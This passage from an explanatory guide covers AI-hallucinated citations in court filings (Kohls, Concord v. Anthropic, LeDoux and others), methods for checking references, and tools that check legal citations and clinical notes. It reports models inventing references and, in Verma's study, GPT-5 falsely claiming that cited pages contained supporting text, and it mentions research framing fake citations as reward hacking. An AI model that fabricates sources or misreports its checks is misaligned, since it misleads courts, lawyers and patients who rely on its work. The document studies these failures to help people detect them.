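2. He pasted some of the points into GPT-4o and, as best he could remember, asked for a short paragraph.
3. In two paragraphs, the model replaced "[cite]" with an invented reference.
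4. He pasted the paragraphs into the declaration and edited their substance extensively. Without the placeholders to remind him, he overlooked both references.

The placeholders were his only record of what was unfinished, and the model erased them. An author who uses placeholders should also list the missing references in a separate document.

According to TechSpot's *Expert defends anti-AI misinformation law using chatbot*, one false reference named the *Journal of Information Technology & Politics* as the publisher of an article called "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior". The journal is real and the title is typical of the field, so someone who has read hundreds of such papers could easily mistake the article for one they had half forgotten.

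The attorney general's lawyers said they had relied on Hancock to identify the literature, according to the challengers' brief, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024). But finding the errors did not require knowledge of misinformation research. The challengers' lawyers searched Google Scholar for a deepfake article by the named author and found none. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, independently confirmed the problem.

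Hancock said he had meant to cite real articles, including one he had co-written, and stood by all his points. The challengers disputed that his own article supported the claim he now cited it for, that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text. They quoted its statement that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. Hancock said the article explains why people may trust misleading audiovisual information more. If the challengers quoted it fairly, the article supports a more cautious claim than the one he swore to. A model generates an invented reference to fit its sentence, so anyone who replaces it with a real one also has to reread the sentence and perhaps weaken it.

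The judge did not decide that dispute. In her January 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota), she accepted that Hancock had made an honest mistake and called his explanation plausible. She still excluded his whole declaration and declined to consider a corrected one, because citing fake sources under penalty of perjury "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was particularly troubled that he typically checked citations with reference software when writing academic articles but had not done so for the declaration.

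The judge also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results. EWI's *Why you must verify AI generated content in your expert report*, from a British institute for expert witnesses, gives lawyers similar advice. *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, a law review article, goes further and argues that lawyers must verify that expert testimony contains no hallucinated citations. The stricter rule seems safer, because Hancock could have truthfully answered that he used GPT-4o and edited the text extensively, and the false references would have remained.

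### A real article with a false title in *Concord v. Anthropic*

In *Concord*, music publishers suing the AI company Anthropic wanted records of its Claude model's prompts and outputs related to song lyrics. They asked for a sample of 25 million records, and Anthropic wanted to provide 1 million. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, submitted a declaration proposing a sample with a relative margin of error of 25%. If 100 in every million records involved lyrics, the estimate could range from about 75 to 125.

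A lawyer at Latham & Watkins, the firm representing Anthropic, found an article through Google that supported her proposal. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025), a colleague says she gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude's citation had the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s attorney from Latham* (2025), it credited "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" to Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel. The linked article is by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, and its title begins "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events".

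The publishers asked how Claude could have ignored the details of the linked article. Claude may have had only the link and never read the page. That would be consistent with the errors, because the link contains the journal's serial number and the year but not the title or the authors. The declaration does not include whether this happened.

The lawyers checked the citation by opening the link, confirming that the article supported Chen's statement and correcting the volume and page numbers, but they did not notice that the title and authors were wrong. They also missed two smaller changes made during formatting, which gave one source a different title and added a word to a company's name in another. Dukanovic does not explain why. The reviewers may have concentrated on whether the article supported the statement and, once they confirmed that it did, seen no reason to suspect the words around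 the link.

The publishers' lawyer checked the names instead. According to PYMNTS, he had learned from one of the supposed authors that the paper did not exist, and he called the citation a "complete fabrication". Anthropic's lawyer checked a different part of the citation. Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* reports that Anthropic's lawyer opened the declaration during the hearing and said the study might be real but cited with the wrong authors.

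The two sides also disagreed about what the real article showed. It recommends a relative margin between 10% and 50%, so Dukanovic called it consistent with Chen's 25%. In Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers objected that a range does not make 25% a settled standard. The choice of margin matters because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the margin's square. A 10% margin needs (25/10)² = 6.25 times as many records as a 25% margin, while a 50% margin needs a quarter as many. The article shows that 25% is a reasonable choice, but not that it is the usual one.

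In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination" in a ruling quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert’s Declaration*. She considered the error less serious than it had first appeared, because a person had found the article and the link worked, but she could not see how a manual check had missed a completely different title. She struck the paragraph containing the citation and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, which was a factor in her decision. She ordered a sample of 5 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic’s Olivia Chen’s declaration* (2025).

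### How courts have treated the evidence

Later American cases ended in very different ways:

| Case | Problem | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Kohls* (January 2025) | Two invented articles and one real study with the wrong authors | The judge excluded the declaration and did not consider a corrected version. |
| *Concord* (May 2025) | A real article with a false title and authors | The judge struck one paragraph and found the rest less credible. |
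| Utah fraud case (August 2025) | Invented quotations, citations and references to regulations | The plaintiff withdrew the report. |
| *Valsartan* (September 2025) | About ten faulty references, some to articles that do not exist | The special master let the expert's opinions in. |
| *LeDoux* (August 2026) | Several invented references | The judge excluded the report, and the plaintiff lost the case. |

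The Utah plaintiff had sued under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. According to Mealey's *Expert Withdrawn After AI Use Causes 'Litany' of Errors* (2025), the judge never had to decide whether to exclude the expert's report because the plaintiff had already withdrawn it.

*Valsartan* concerns NDMA, a carcinogen, in blood-pressure medicines. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) quotes both sides. The plaintiff's lawyers said their toxicologist had made ten citation errors, largely in two pages of background, and that none affected his analysis. The defendants replied that he had taken wording from the fake sources and had at first testified that he had read them. The special master decided that his opinions otherwise rested on a reliable scientific method. The defendants could question him about the references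 at trial and perhaps recover their costs. The judge later ruled for the defendants without a trial.

In *LeDoux*, a nurse said the Army had court-martialled her after she took tainted supplements. *Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2026) notes that two of her experts cited the same articles with the same errors, which suggested that her lawyer had helped write their reports. That month, the lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that the lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped prepare the reports and that the false citations came from two AI tools. The judge fined the lawyer $3,000 in July, then excluded one expert's report in August because its invented references made his opinions unreliable.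 Without that report, the nurse lacked the evidence to go to trial, and the judge permanently dismissed her claims.

Candor does not explain why *Kohls* and *Valsartan* had different outcomes. Hancock admitted his errors within weeks, but the judge in *Kohls* excluded his whole declaration. The toxicologist in *Valsartan*, by the defendants' account, first insisted that the articles were real, yet the special master did not exclude his opinions. The judge mainly considered whether she could still trust the witness, while the special master considered whether the scientific method was sound without the false references. The stage of the case may also have mattered. The special master was deciding what a jury could hear, and jurors can judge a witness's credibility after cross-examination. In *Kohls*, the judge was weighing written declarations herself.

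These decisions do not bind other courts, so lawyers can't count on the milder treatment. They also can't count on being allowed to fix the error. The judges excluded Hancock's declaration even though he offered correct references, and the paragraph in the Anthropic case even though the company supplied the real article.

### How to check a scholarly reference

Many articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the article's page on the publisher's website. A reviewer can check a reference in this order:

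1. **Follow the DOI or link.** If it leads nowhere, it may be invented or mistyped.
2. **Compare every detail.** Read the title, authors, journal, year, volume and pages on the article's page against the reference, one at a time.
3. **Open the journal's contents page.** If there is no working DOI, find the cited volume and see which article begins on the cited page.
4. **Search for the title and the authors.** Try the full title first, then a distinctive part of it, because the article may be in a different journal.
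5. **Read the article itself.** Find the passage that supports the expert's statement, and check the publisher's page for a retraction, which is a notice withdrawing the article.

The second step would have caught the error in *Concord*, where the link worked. A false reference that the judge examined in *LeDoux* needs a different route:

| Detail | *Concord* reference | *LeDoux* reference |
|---|---|---|
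| Title | Wrong | Right at the start, wrong at the end |
| Authors | Wrong | Wrong |
| Journal | Right | Wrong |
| Year | Right | Wrong (2022 instead of 2019) |

The *LeDoux* reference names *Forensic Chemistry*, but the article appeared in *Forensic Science International*, so the contents pages of *Forensic Chemistry* would not list it. Searching for the first half of the title should find it. The reviewer can then correct the reference, but still has to read the article, because the expert may never have read it.

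Lexis and Westlaw cover most of the American judgments that a brief is likely to cite, but no single database contains all published research, so one failed search is weaker evidence that an article is invented than that a case is. The contents page of the cited journal issue is more decisive because it lists everything in that issue. Many articles are behind a paywall. The free abstract is enough to confirm that an article exists, but it may leave out the limits of the finding.

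A lawyer can work out what a court decided, but may not know whether a study of mice, or of 40 patients, justifies the expert's conclusion. A lawyer or paralegal can do the first four steps, but the expert should do the fifth, judging support, and give the lawyer a copy of each article with the supporting passage marked. The lawyer can then compare the first page of each copy with the reference. If the expert cannot supply an article, they should explain why before anyone signs.

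Scientific studies have no equivalent of the legal citator, which marks cases that have been overruled. Journals publish a notice when they retract an article, but usually not when later research contradicts it. The expert therefore has to search for newer and contrary studies, which is the coverage check for this kind of document. The expert should also check the cited articles for findings that may help the other side, like the passage in Hancock's own article that the challengers quoted against him.

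## Software that checks legal citations and quotations

A lawyer with 40 citations to check can leave part of the work to software. A full check has six steps, although many tools do only some of them:

1. Extract the citations from the brief.
2. Look up each citation number in a database of judgments.
3. Compare the name, court and year in the brief with those of the judgment found.
4. Match each quotation against the judgment's text.
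5. Retrieve later decisions that overruled or criticised the judgment.
6. Judge whether the cited passage supports the proposition.

The first five steps are mostly database lookups or string comparisons. They give the same answer each time, and a reviewer can see how the software reached it. The sixth depends on what two passages mean, so tools generally give it to a language model, which can misread a judgment just as the drafting model did.

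The invented roofing brief from earlier shows what each step can catch:

| Case | Problem | Step that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| *Hollis* | Invented, with a tax case's number | 3 |
| *Marden* | Wrong number, and overruled | 3 for the number, then 5 once someone corrects it |
| *Teller* | Invented quotation | 4 |
| *Pruett* | Quotation from a dissent | 6 |
| *Garrow* | Adverse case missing from the draft | None |

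A tool that stopped after step 2 would pass all four cited cases, because each number leads to some real judgment.

### Extraction and lookup

Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, publishes detailed documentation of the first two steps. According to its *Eyecite Citation Extractor*, the eyecite program finds both full citations in a text, such as "Bush v. Gore, 531 U.S. 98", and short ones, such as "Id., at 101", which means page 101 of the authority just cited. A brief often gives the full citation once and then quotes the case several times, so a checker has to work out which case each "Id." refers to before it can check the quotation.

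A second program looks up the volume, series and page among more than 18 million citations. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lists five possible results:

| Code | Meaning | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The number leads to a case | Compare the name, court and year |
| 300 | The number fits more than one case | Choose the right one ("1 H. 150" could be in Ohio or Hawaii) |
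| 400 | No known series has this name, as in "33 Umbrella 422" | Look for a typing error or an invention |
| 404 | The format is valid, but the database has no such case | Search elsewhere |
| 429 | The request was over the limit | Submit the remaining citations again |

A citation can get code 200 even when the brief names the wrong case. The false citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* would get this code because its number belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. The service returns the name of the case it found, and the user or another program has to compare that name with the one in the brief.

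The service looks up at most 250 citations per request, so a checker that ignored code 429 could report a very long brief as clean without having looked up most of its citations. CourtListener's public search page has a tighter limit. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that if someone pastes in a longer passage, the page looks up only the first citation. A user who pasted in a whole brief and saw a real case appear could wrongly conclude that every citation had passed.

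The service does not look up statutes or law journals either. A reviewer has to check those separately.

### Cases the database lacks

Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of these were Westlaw or Lexis citations, which use the companies' own numbering and often refer to unpublished decisions. At that rate, a lookup would miss about four citations in a brief with 40 genuine ones. It would also miss foreign judgments, because CourtListener covers only American courts.

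A failed search therefore means more when the database is more complete. CanLII, a free public database of Canadian law, is nearly complete for decisions after 2001, so a recent Canadian case missing from it is much more suspicious than an American case missing from CourtListener.

Some models flag a genuine citation as false when a database search doesn't find the case. Liu and colleagues' test set included genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 more often searched elsewhere before deciding.

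*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found a similar problem with citations of published works. Database verification alone matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent works from works missing from its databases. The researchers then had a model with web search re-examine only the citations that the databases had not confirmed, so this second stage could not catch a real work cited for a claim it does not contain.

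Commercial databases cover more unpublished decisions. Clearbrief, which works inside Microsoft Word, can also verify citations that use Westlaw numbers by matching them to its own case collection, its maker told LawNext (*Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report*, 2025). Before buying any checker, a firm should ask which courts and years its database covers and whether its reports distinguish "not found" from "does not exist".

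### Names and quotations that nearly match

Software that compares case names has to allow for some differences, because lawyers abbreviate. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a journalist's small trial in which CiteCheck AI caught the fake citations but also rejected some genuine ones. It marked one as invalid because the citation had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice", and it rated the two names only 71.7% similar. The journalist preferred these false alarms to missed fakes. A looser setting would have accepted the abbreviation, but might also have accepted a different case with a similar name.

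Loose matching is more dangerous for quotations. Suppose a judgment reads, "A builder who conceals a defect is not liable to a later owner who could have found it by inspection." If the draft leaves out "not", 19 of the 20 words still match. A tool that accepts any 90% match would pass a quotation that means the opposite of the original. Requiring an exact match would catch the omission, but would also flag every bracketed capital letter and scanning error.

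Software that shows how a quotation differs from its source doesn't need a cut-off, because the reviewer decides whether a change matters. The Quotation Analysis feature in Westlaw's Quick Check highlights additions, omissions and changes and shows the surrounding text, according to Thomson Reuters' *Quick Check Mischaracterization Identification* (2024). Highlighting works well for a missing "not", but it can't help with a quotation that is accurate but out of context, because there is no difference to highlight.

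### Later treatment

Because citators rely on citations between cases, they can miss a case that has lost its force indirectly. For one version of this problem, Shepard's has an "At Risk" signal, which marks a case that relied on a second case for a point of law that a third case later overruled (LexisNexis, 2025). No court has overruled the marked case itself, but its reasoning has lost its support.

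A court can also reject a rule without mentioning the earlier case that stated it, which leaves the citator no link to follow. Filevine, which sells a rival product, reports that its software caught all 14 such "silent" overrulings in a set of cases, while Shepard's and KeyCite caught none. Filevine ran the test itself and chose a kind of error that suits its product, so the result shows that citators can miss these overrulings but not how often this affects a real brief.

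People who use free tools have fewer options. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it with more than 80 volunteer legal experts, but Hicks still recommends a commercial citator for finding overturned cases.

### Judging whether a case supports the point

In 2024, Thomson Reuters added a language model to Quick Check that compares an uploaded brief with the cases it cites and explains possible problems, such as a selective quotation or a misinterpreted holding. Clearbrief gives a "semantic score", and a low score may mean the source does not support the writer's claim. LawNext reports that Clearbrief uses no generative AI for this, so it cannot invent text. The score can still be misleading. Measures of semantic similarity often rate a sentence and its negation as close because both are about the same thing.

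These descriptions come from the vendors or from trade reporting on their launches, and they do not show how often the products are right. The often-quoted Stanford figures, from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), measure how often AI research assistants from Westlaw and Lexis answered legal questions correctly, not how often the companies' citation checkers found errors in a brief. Two independent studies from 2026 measured citation checking, but they tested general-purpose models, not the commercial products.

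Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations a passage from a court opinion or brief, together with the text of the cited page. The models had to say whether the page supported the passage. Verma, who works at Bloomberg, created the errors by changing real citations in three ways:

| Change to the citation | Errors caught in court opinions | Errors caught in briefs |
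|---|---|---|
| Replaced with an unrelated case | 95% to 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Replaced with another case cited in the same document | 74% to 93% | Not tested |
| Same case, wrong page | 37% to 61% | 52% to 83% |

The models were good at detecting when a cited case was on the wrong subject, but much worse at detecting when the cited page of the right case did not make the point. In one example, a court opinion quoted from an earlier judgment that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page to one about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its output included the false claim that the page explicitly contained a sentence about context.

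In roughly two thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation claimed that the page expressly contained text that was not there. This second fabrication could easily reassure a reviewer who reads the explanation but not the page. String matching could catch many of these fabrications if the software required the model to copy out the supporting words. The software could then search the page for those words and reject the answer if they were missing.

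Verma also told the models to check that quoted words appeared on the page and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. All of them caught more wrong pages but also flagged more sound citations. With briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate rose from 82.7% to 89.2% and its false-alarm rate from 11.9% to 19.0%.

A wrong page number is often a harmless slip, and the substitutions were artificial. Three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the point. That would make the models look worse than they were. But the test was easier than real checking in one respect, because the models did not have to find the judgment themselves.

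Liu and colleagues tested that harder task by planting errors in excerpts from old briefs and letting models search CourtListener and the web. Across all types of error, GPT-5 caught 84.4% with these tools and 58.2% without them. It caught 95.2% of quotations with a word or two changed, 83.2% of misrepresented holdings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Missing page numbers in free databases partly explain the last figure, but Verma's results suggest that supplying the page would not solve the problem.

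Only 40.8% of GPT-5's flags were correct. Claude Code, an AI agent running the Opus 4.8 model, flagged more accurately (76.1% correct) but caught only 62.8% of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained a planted error. In a brief with fewer errors, a smaller share of the flags would be correct.

GPT-5 also reached its limit of 30 actions on 29.5% of the excerpts, even though the excerpts had a median of only two citations. Sometimes this was because it repeated searches that had already failed. Some of the errors it missed were in citations it had not finished checking. A checker's report should therefore list every citation and show which steps the software completed for each, so that readers don't mistake an unchecked citation for a sound one.

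Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free tool that checks whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims they are cited for. It can process a document in about eight minutes. Its developers tried it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, but the announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

### What a flag means in a brief with 40 citations

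Suppose that two of a brief's 40 citations are false, and that a tool catches 95% of false citations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. On average:

- Correct flags: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- Wrong flags: 38 × 0.05 = 1.9
- Chance of missing at least one false citation: 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

The reviewer gets about four flags, and about half are wrong. Four cases are few enough to look up by hand, but after finding two or three false alarms, the reviewer may dismiss the last flag without opening the case. Even if all 40 citations were sound, the tool would flag at least one about 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

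The 10% assumes that the tool misses each false citation independently of the other. If it always caught both or missed both, for example because they came from the same unreadable judgment, the chance of missing anything would fall to 5%, but every miss would leave two false citations in the brief.

A 95% detection rate is realistic for citations to unrelated cases but too high for subtler errors. The table below uses the rates that Verma measured on briefs, for an example in which both false citations give the wrong page of the right case.

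| Checker | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical tool (95% and 5%) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 4.5 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with stricter instructions | 1.8 | 7.2 | 20% |

Newer models may do better, but Verma's results are a reason to test them before assuming so. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is supposed to be less capable.

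Given these rates, it makes sense for software to look up every citation, compare names and mark changes in quotations, and for a person to open every case that the software could not find or that did not match. To check whether a case supports the claim it is cited for, the person should read the cited passage even when the software has passed the citation. The model's assessment is still useful for deciding which passages to read first.

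Like a manual check, a software check should come after all editing. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) describes a Maryland firm whose lawyers had researched their cases in Westlaw but said that an AI editing tool then introduced errors into the briefs.

### Authority that no citation points to

The calculations above cover only citations in the brief. To find a missing case such as *Garrow*, software has to search by legal issue. Westlaw's Quick Check Judicial does this for up to six briefs from the same dispute. Its "Omitted Authority" tab lists relevant cases that one or both sides left out, according to Thomson Reuters' *Quick Check Brings More AI Firepower to Your Workflow*. In the roofing case, a lawyer could upload the draft and see whether *Garrow* appears in that tab.

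If the tab lists nothing important, that is only weak evidence that nothing is missing from the draft. The software may have searched for cases similar to the draft's argument and missed a decisive adverse case that uses different terms. The lawyer still needs the separate list of authorities prepared before opening the draft.

Missing arguments are even harder for software to find. Hicks cites research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. Every citation in such a brief could be accurate. Hicks's remedy is to rely on a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

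### Courts and automated checking

Thomson Reuters markets Quick Check Judicial to judges, but that does not show how many courts use it. UNC Law Library says automated checkers can help lawyers avoid hallucinated authorities, "as can actually locating and reading the case". It also describes finding such errors as a burden on court staff.

Court rules have so far focused on the people who file documents. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that in November 2026 the federal appeals court in Denver adopted a rule requiring lawyers and people who represent themselves to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. A clean software report alone would presumably not satisfy this rule. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to violations by striking the document, refusing to consider the affected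 issue, dismissing the appeal or imposing a fine.

National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* argues that courts can discover a breach of AI disclosure rules only after the document is filed. A court could shorten the delay by looking up every citation as soon as a brief arrives. But if it used CourtListener alone, its staff would have to investigate about four "not found" results for every honest brief with 40 citations. The staff could not treat those results as proof of fabrication, and people without Westlaw or Lexis would have the most trouble showing that their cases were real.

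## Software that checks clinical notes for missing and invented facts

Software that checks clinical notes has to compare meanings, usually with a language model, because a good note rewords the conversation. For example, "it burns when I pass urine" becomes "dysuria". Unlike a legal citation, a note usually has no number to look up or exact words to match. In published tests, software that checks notes is fairly good at recognising invented or altered facts but poor at detecting missing ones.

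### Links and statement checks

The simplest aid is a link from each sentence in the draft to the transcript passage that supports it. Following a link is much quicker than searching the transcript. In the bladder-infection note, "Nitrofurantoin 100 mg" would link to the line where the doctor prescribes it, while the invented examination would have no link or a link to an irrelevant line. The reviewer still has to read past the linked words in case the speaker takes them back, as with the thumb spica.

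These links cannot reveal an omission because they start from sentences in the draft. The note has no sentence about the penicillin allergy, so the reviewer has nothing to click. Software could highlight every transcript line that no note sentence links to. In the ten-line example, it would highlight the allergy and the remark about collecting the prescription, and a doctor would see at once which one matters. Finding the omission would be harder in real consultations, such as those Asgari's group studied. There, the software would highlight about 80 transcript sentences if each note sentence linked to one, and most of them would not belong in the note.

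Other tools do the support check themselves. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks statements in AI-drafted text against the patient's record instead of general medical knowledge (CAP Today, *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*).

The test set contained 13,070 statements from the hospital courses of 100 patients, and at least three clinicians labelled each one. The system agreed with the clinicians 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*.

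The 93.2% is overall agreement, not a detection rate. As with rare contract clauses, agreement can be high even if a tool misses most of the errors, so a hospital needs to know separately how many false statements the tool catches and how many true ones it flags. A check against the record also can't catch an error that the record already contains.

### Judges that read the whole note

An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the source and the draft, then reports errors or gives a score. Judges are fast and can agree well with clinicians on general quality. *Artificial Authority*, a review of their use in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a model rated summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. Its agreement with clinicians was about 0.82, where 1 is perfect, and it took 22 seconds per summary. But a summary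 can score well on all nine qualities and still omit an allergy, so agreement on quality does not show that a judge can find a particular missing fact.

Fox and colleagues tested that ability directly in the companion paper to their census. For each consultation, they used models to list the facts in the transcript and repair a reference note until it matched the list. They then paired the repaired notes with copies that each contained one planted error. Of the 500 pairs, 298 had a fact removed from the copy and 202 had something added or altered. The main results use 112 sound notes and 495 of the pairs, 293 of which are omissions.

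The eight judges they compared cover every combination of three choices:

- **What to check:** only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing.
- **How to answer:** yes or no, or a score from 0 to 10.
- **How often to ask:** once, or eight times with the answers averaged.

The main measure is how often a judge scores a faulty note below the same note without the fault, with a tie counting as half. A judge that can't tell the notes apart gets 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. The best of the eight designs scored the note with an omission lower in 43% of pairs and scored both notes the same in 41%, so its result was 0.43 + 0.41/2, or about 0.63. In the other 16% of pairs, it scored the note with the omission higher.

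| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | False content (0.5 = chance) | Omissions (0.5 = chance) | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and omissions | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and omissions | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
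| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and omissions | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and omissions | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight designs did well on false content (0.79 to 0.94) but stayed close to chance on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). Even 0.63 overstates how well the best design would work in a clinic, which has only one version of each note and no sound version to compare it with. When judging single notes (last two columns), the designs either flagged very few notes of any kind or flagged many sound ones too. The two that flagged over 40% of notes with omissions also flagged about a third of the sound notes.

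Instructing a judge to report omissions helped a little. A judge that Composo, the researchers' company, uses in its own product had a line in its instructions saying that omissions are not errors, and it flagged 16.4% of the notes with omissions. Deleting that line lowered the rate to 13.1%, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of sound notes. Buyers have reason to ask for a judge's instructions, because one described as checking notes for errors may not look for omissions.

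The eight designs are deliberately simple, and the researchers did not let them reason before answering, which keeps cost and delay low. When allowed to reason at length, one design improved from 0.570 to 0.670 on omissions in a subset of 151 pairs, but the gap between its performance on false content and on omissions also grew. Two designs retested with a Gemini model also did much better on false content than on omissions. But one of them flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and less than 4% of sound ones, so a better model can make a simple judge somewhat useful.

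### The same gap outside medicine

Language models also miss omissions in non-clinical text. For AbsenceBench, Fu and colleagues had 14 models list the lines missing from copies of poems, number sequences and code changes. Each copy lacked about a tenth of the original's lines. A simple program could do this task perfectly, but the best model's average F1 score was 71.2%. F1 combines the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were really missing.

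Three of the models also did the opposite task, finding lines from *Harry Potter* that the researchers had inserted into poems. All three scored about 99.5% on this task, compared with 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on finding missing lines. Surprisingly, models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for clinical notes, where a single missing fact can matter.

Putting a visible marker at each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9% to 83.3%. This supports the attention-based explanation but offers no practical remedy, because anyone who knew where to put the marker in a clinical note would already have found the omission.

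These models were from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better on lists of lines. But the clinical task is harder, because a note rewords the transcript, so the judge can't match lines, and because most of what the note leaves out should be left out. Other studies mostly found similar results. Fox and colleagues cite one in which models reviewing answer lists caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. They also cite a study of mental-health chatbots that found the opposite, although it used a different task and measure.

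### Asking about one fact at a time

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge no particular fact to look for. "Does this note record that penicillin gave the patient a rash?" is a question that a model can answer by searching the note. The remedy is therefore to give software the job a person does with a fact list. The pipeline that Fox and colleagues built works in five steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, so that the note's gaps cannot influence the list. It found about 39 per consultation.
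2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicated facts and grades how much each remaining one matters.
3. For each fact, a model answers whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. The software looks again for any fact that appears to be absent.
5. It flags the note if at least one critical fact is missing.

The fifth step, flagging any note that lacks a critical fact, caught 20.6% of notes with omissions in the 151-pair subset. Flagging notes that covered a low share of the facts caught only 7.6%, with the same answers and the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The share-based method caught fewer because one missing fact among 38 lowers the share by less than three percentage points, and sound notes vary by more than that.

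The list must also be selective. A cruder version flagged any note missing even one of about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation, which meant flagging 98.7% of sound notes. With the filtered list, flagging notes for any missing fact, not just critical ones, raised detection to 59.0% but also flagged 35.7% of sound notes, because concise notes properly leave out less important facts.

The second method uses a single prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Under this prompt, the model lists the transcript's facts and then checks each one. The prompt worked poorly when the model could not reason before scoring, but given enough space to reason, the model scored nearly all sound notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower.

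| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its grade and a transcript quotation | A score below 10 |
| Cost of checking one note | $0.45 | About $0.05 |

The single prompt catches more and costs a tenth as much as the pipeline, but the reviewer has to go back through the whole transcript to check its flag. The pipeline's flag might read "clindamycin allergy", which a doctor can check in seconds. The pipeline is also poor at catching fabrications, because an invented examination doesn't reduce the number of real facts in the note. A clinic using it would need a separate check that the transcript supports each statement in the note.

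Asking about each fact seems to matter more than having the list. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. The simpler version of the pipeline, which asks about each fact but doesn't grade the facts, reached 0.786 on the same pairs. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, which scores clinical summaries for "factual presence", also reports that a panel of models can reliably replicate expert judgement.

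The pipeline could have an unfair advantage on this test, because the researchers also built the test by first listing facts from the transcript. The cruder version's score is partial evidence against this. That version used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, yet it scored 0.801 on the same pairs when the researchers ranked notes by coverage. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time. The physician didn't know which had produced which verdict, but was one of the study's authors.

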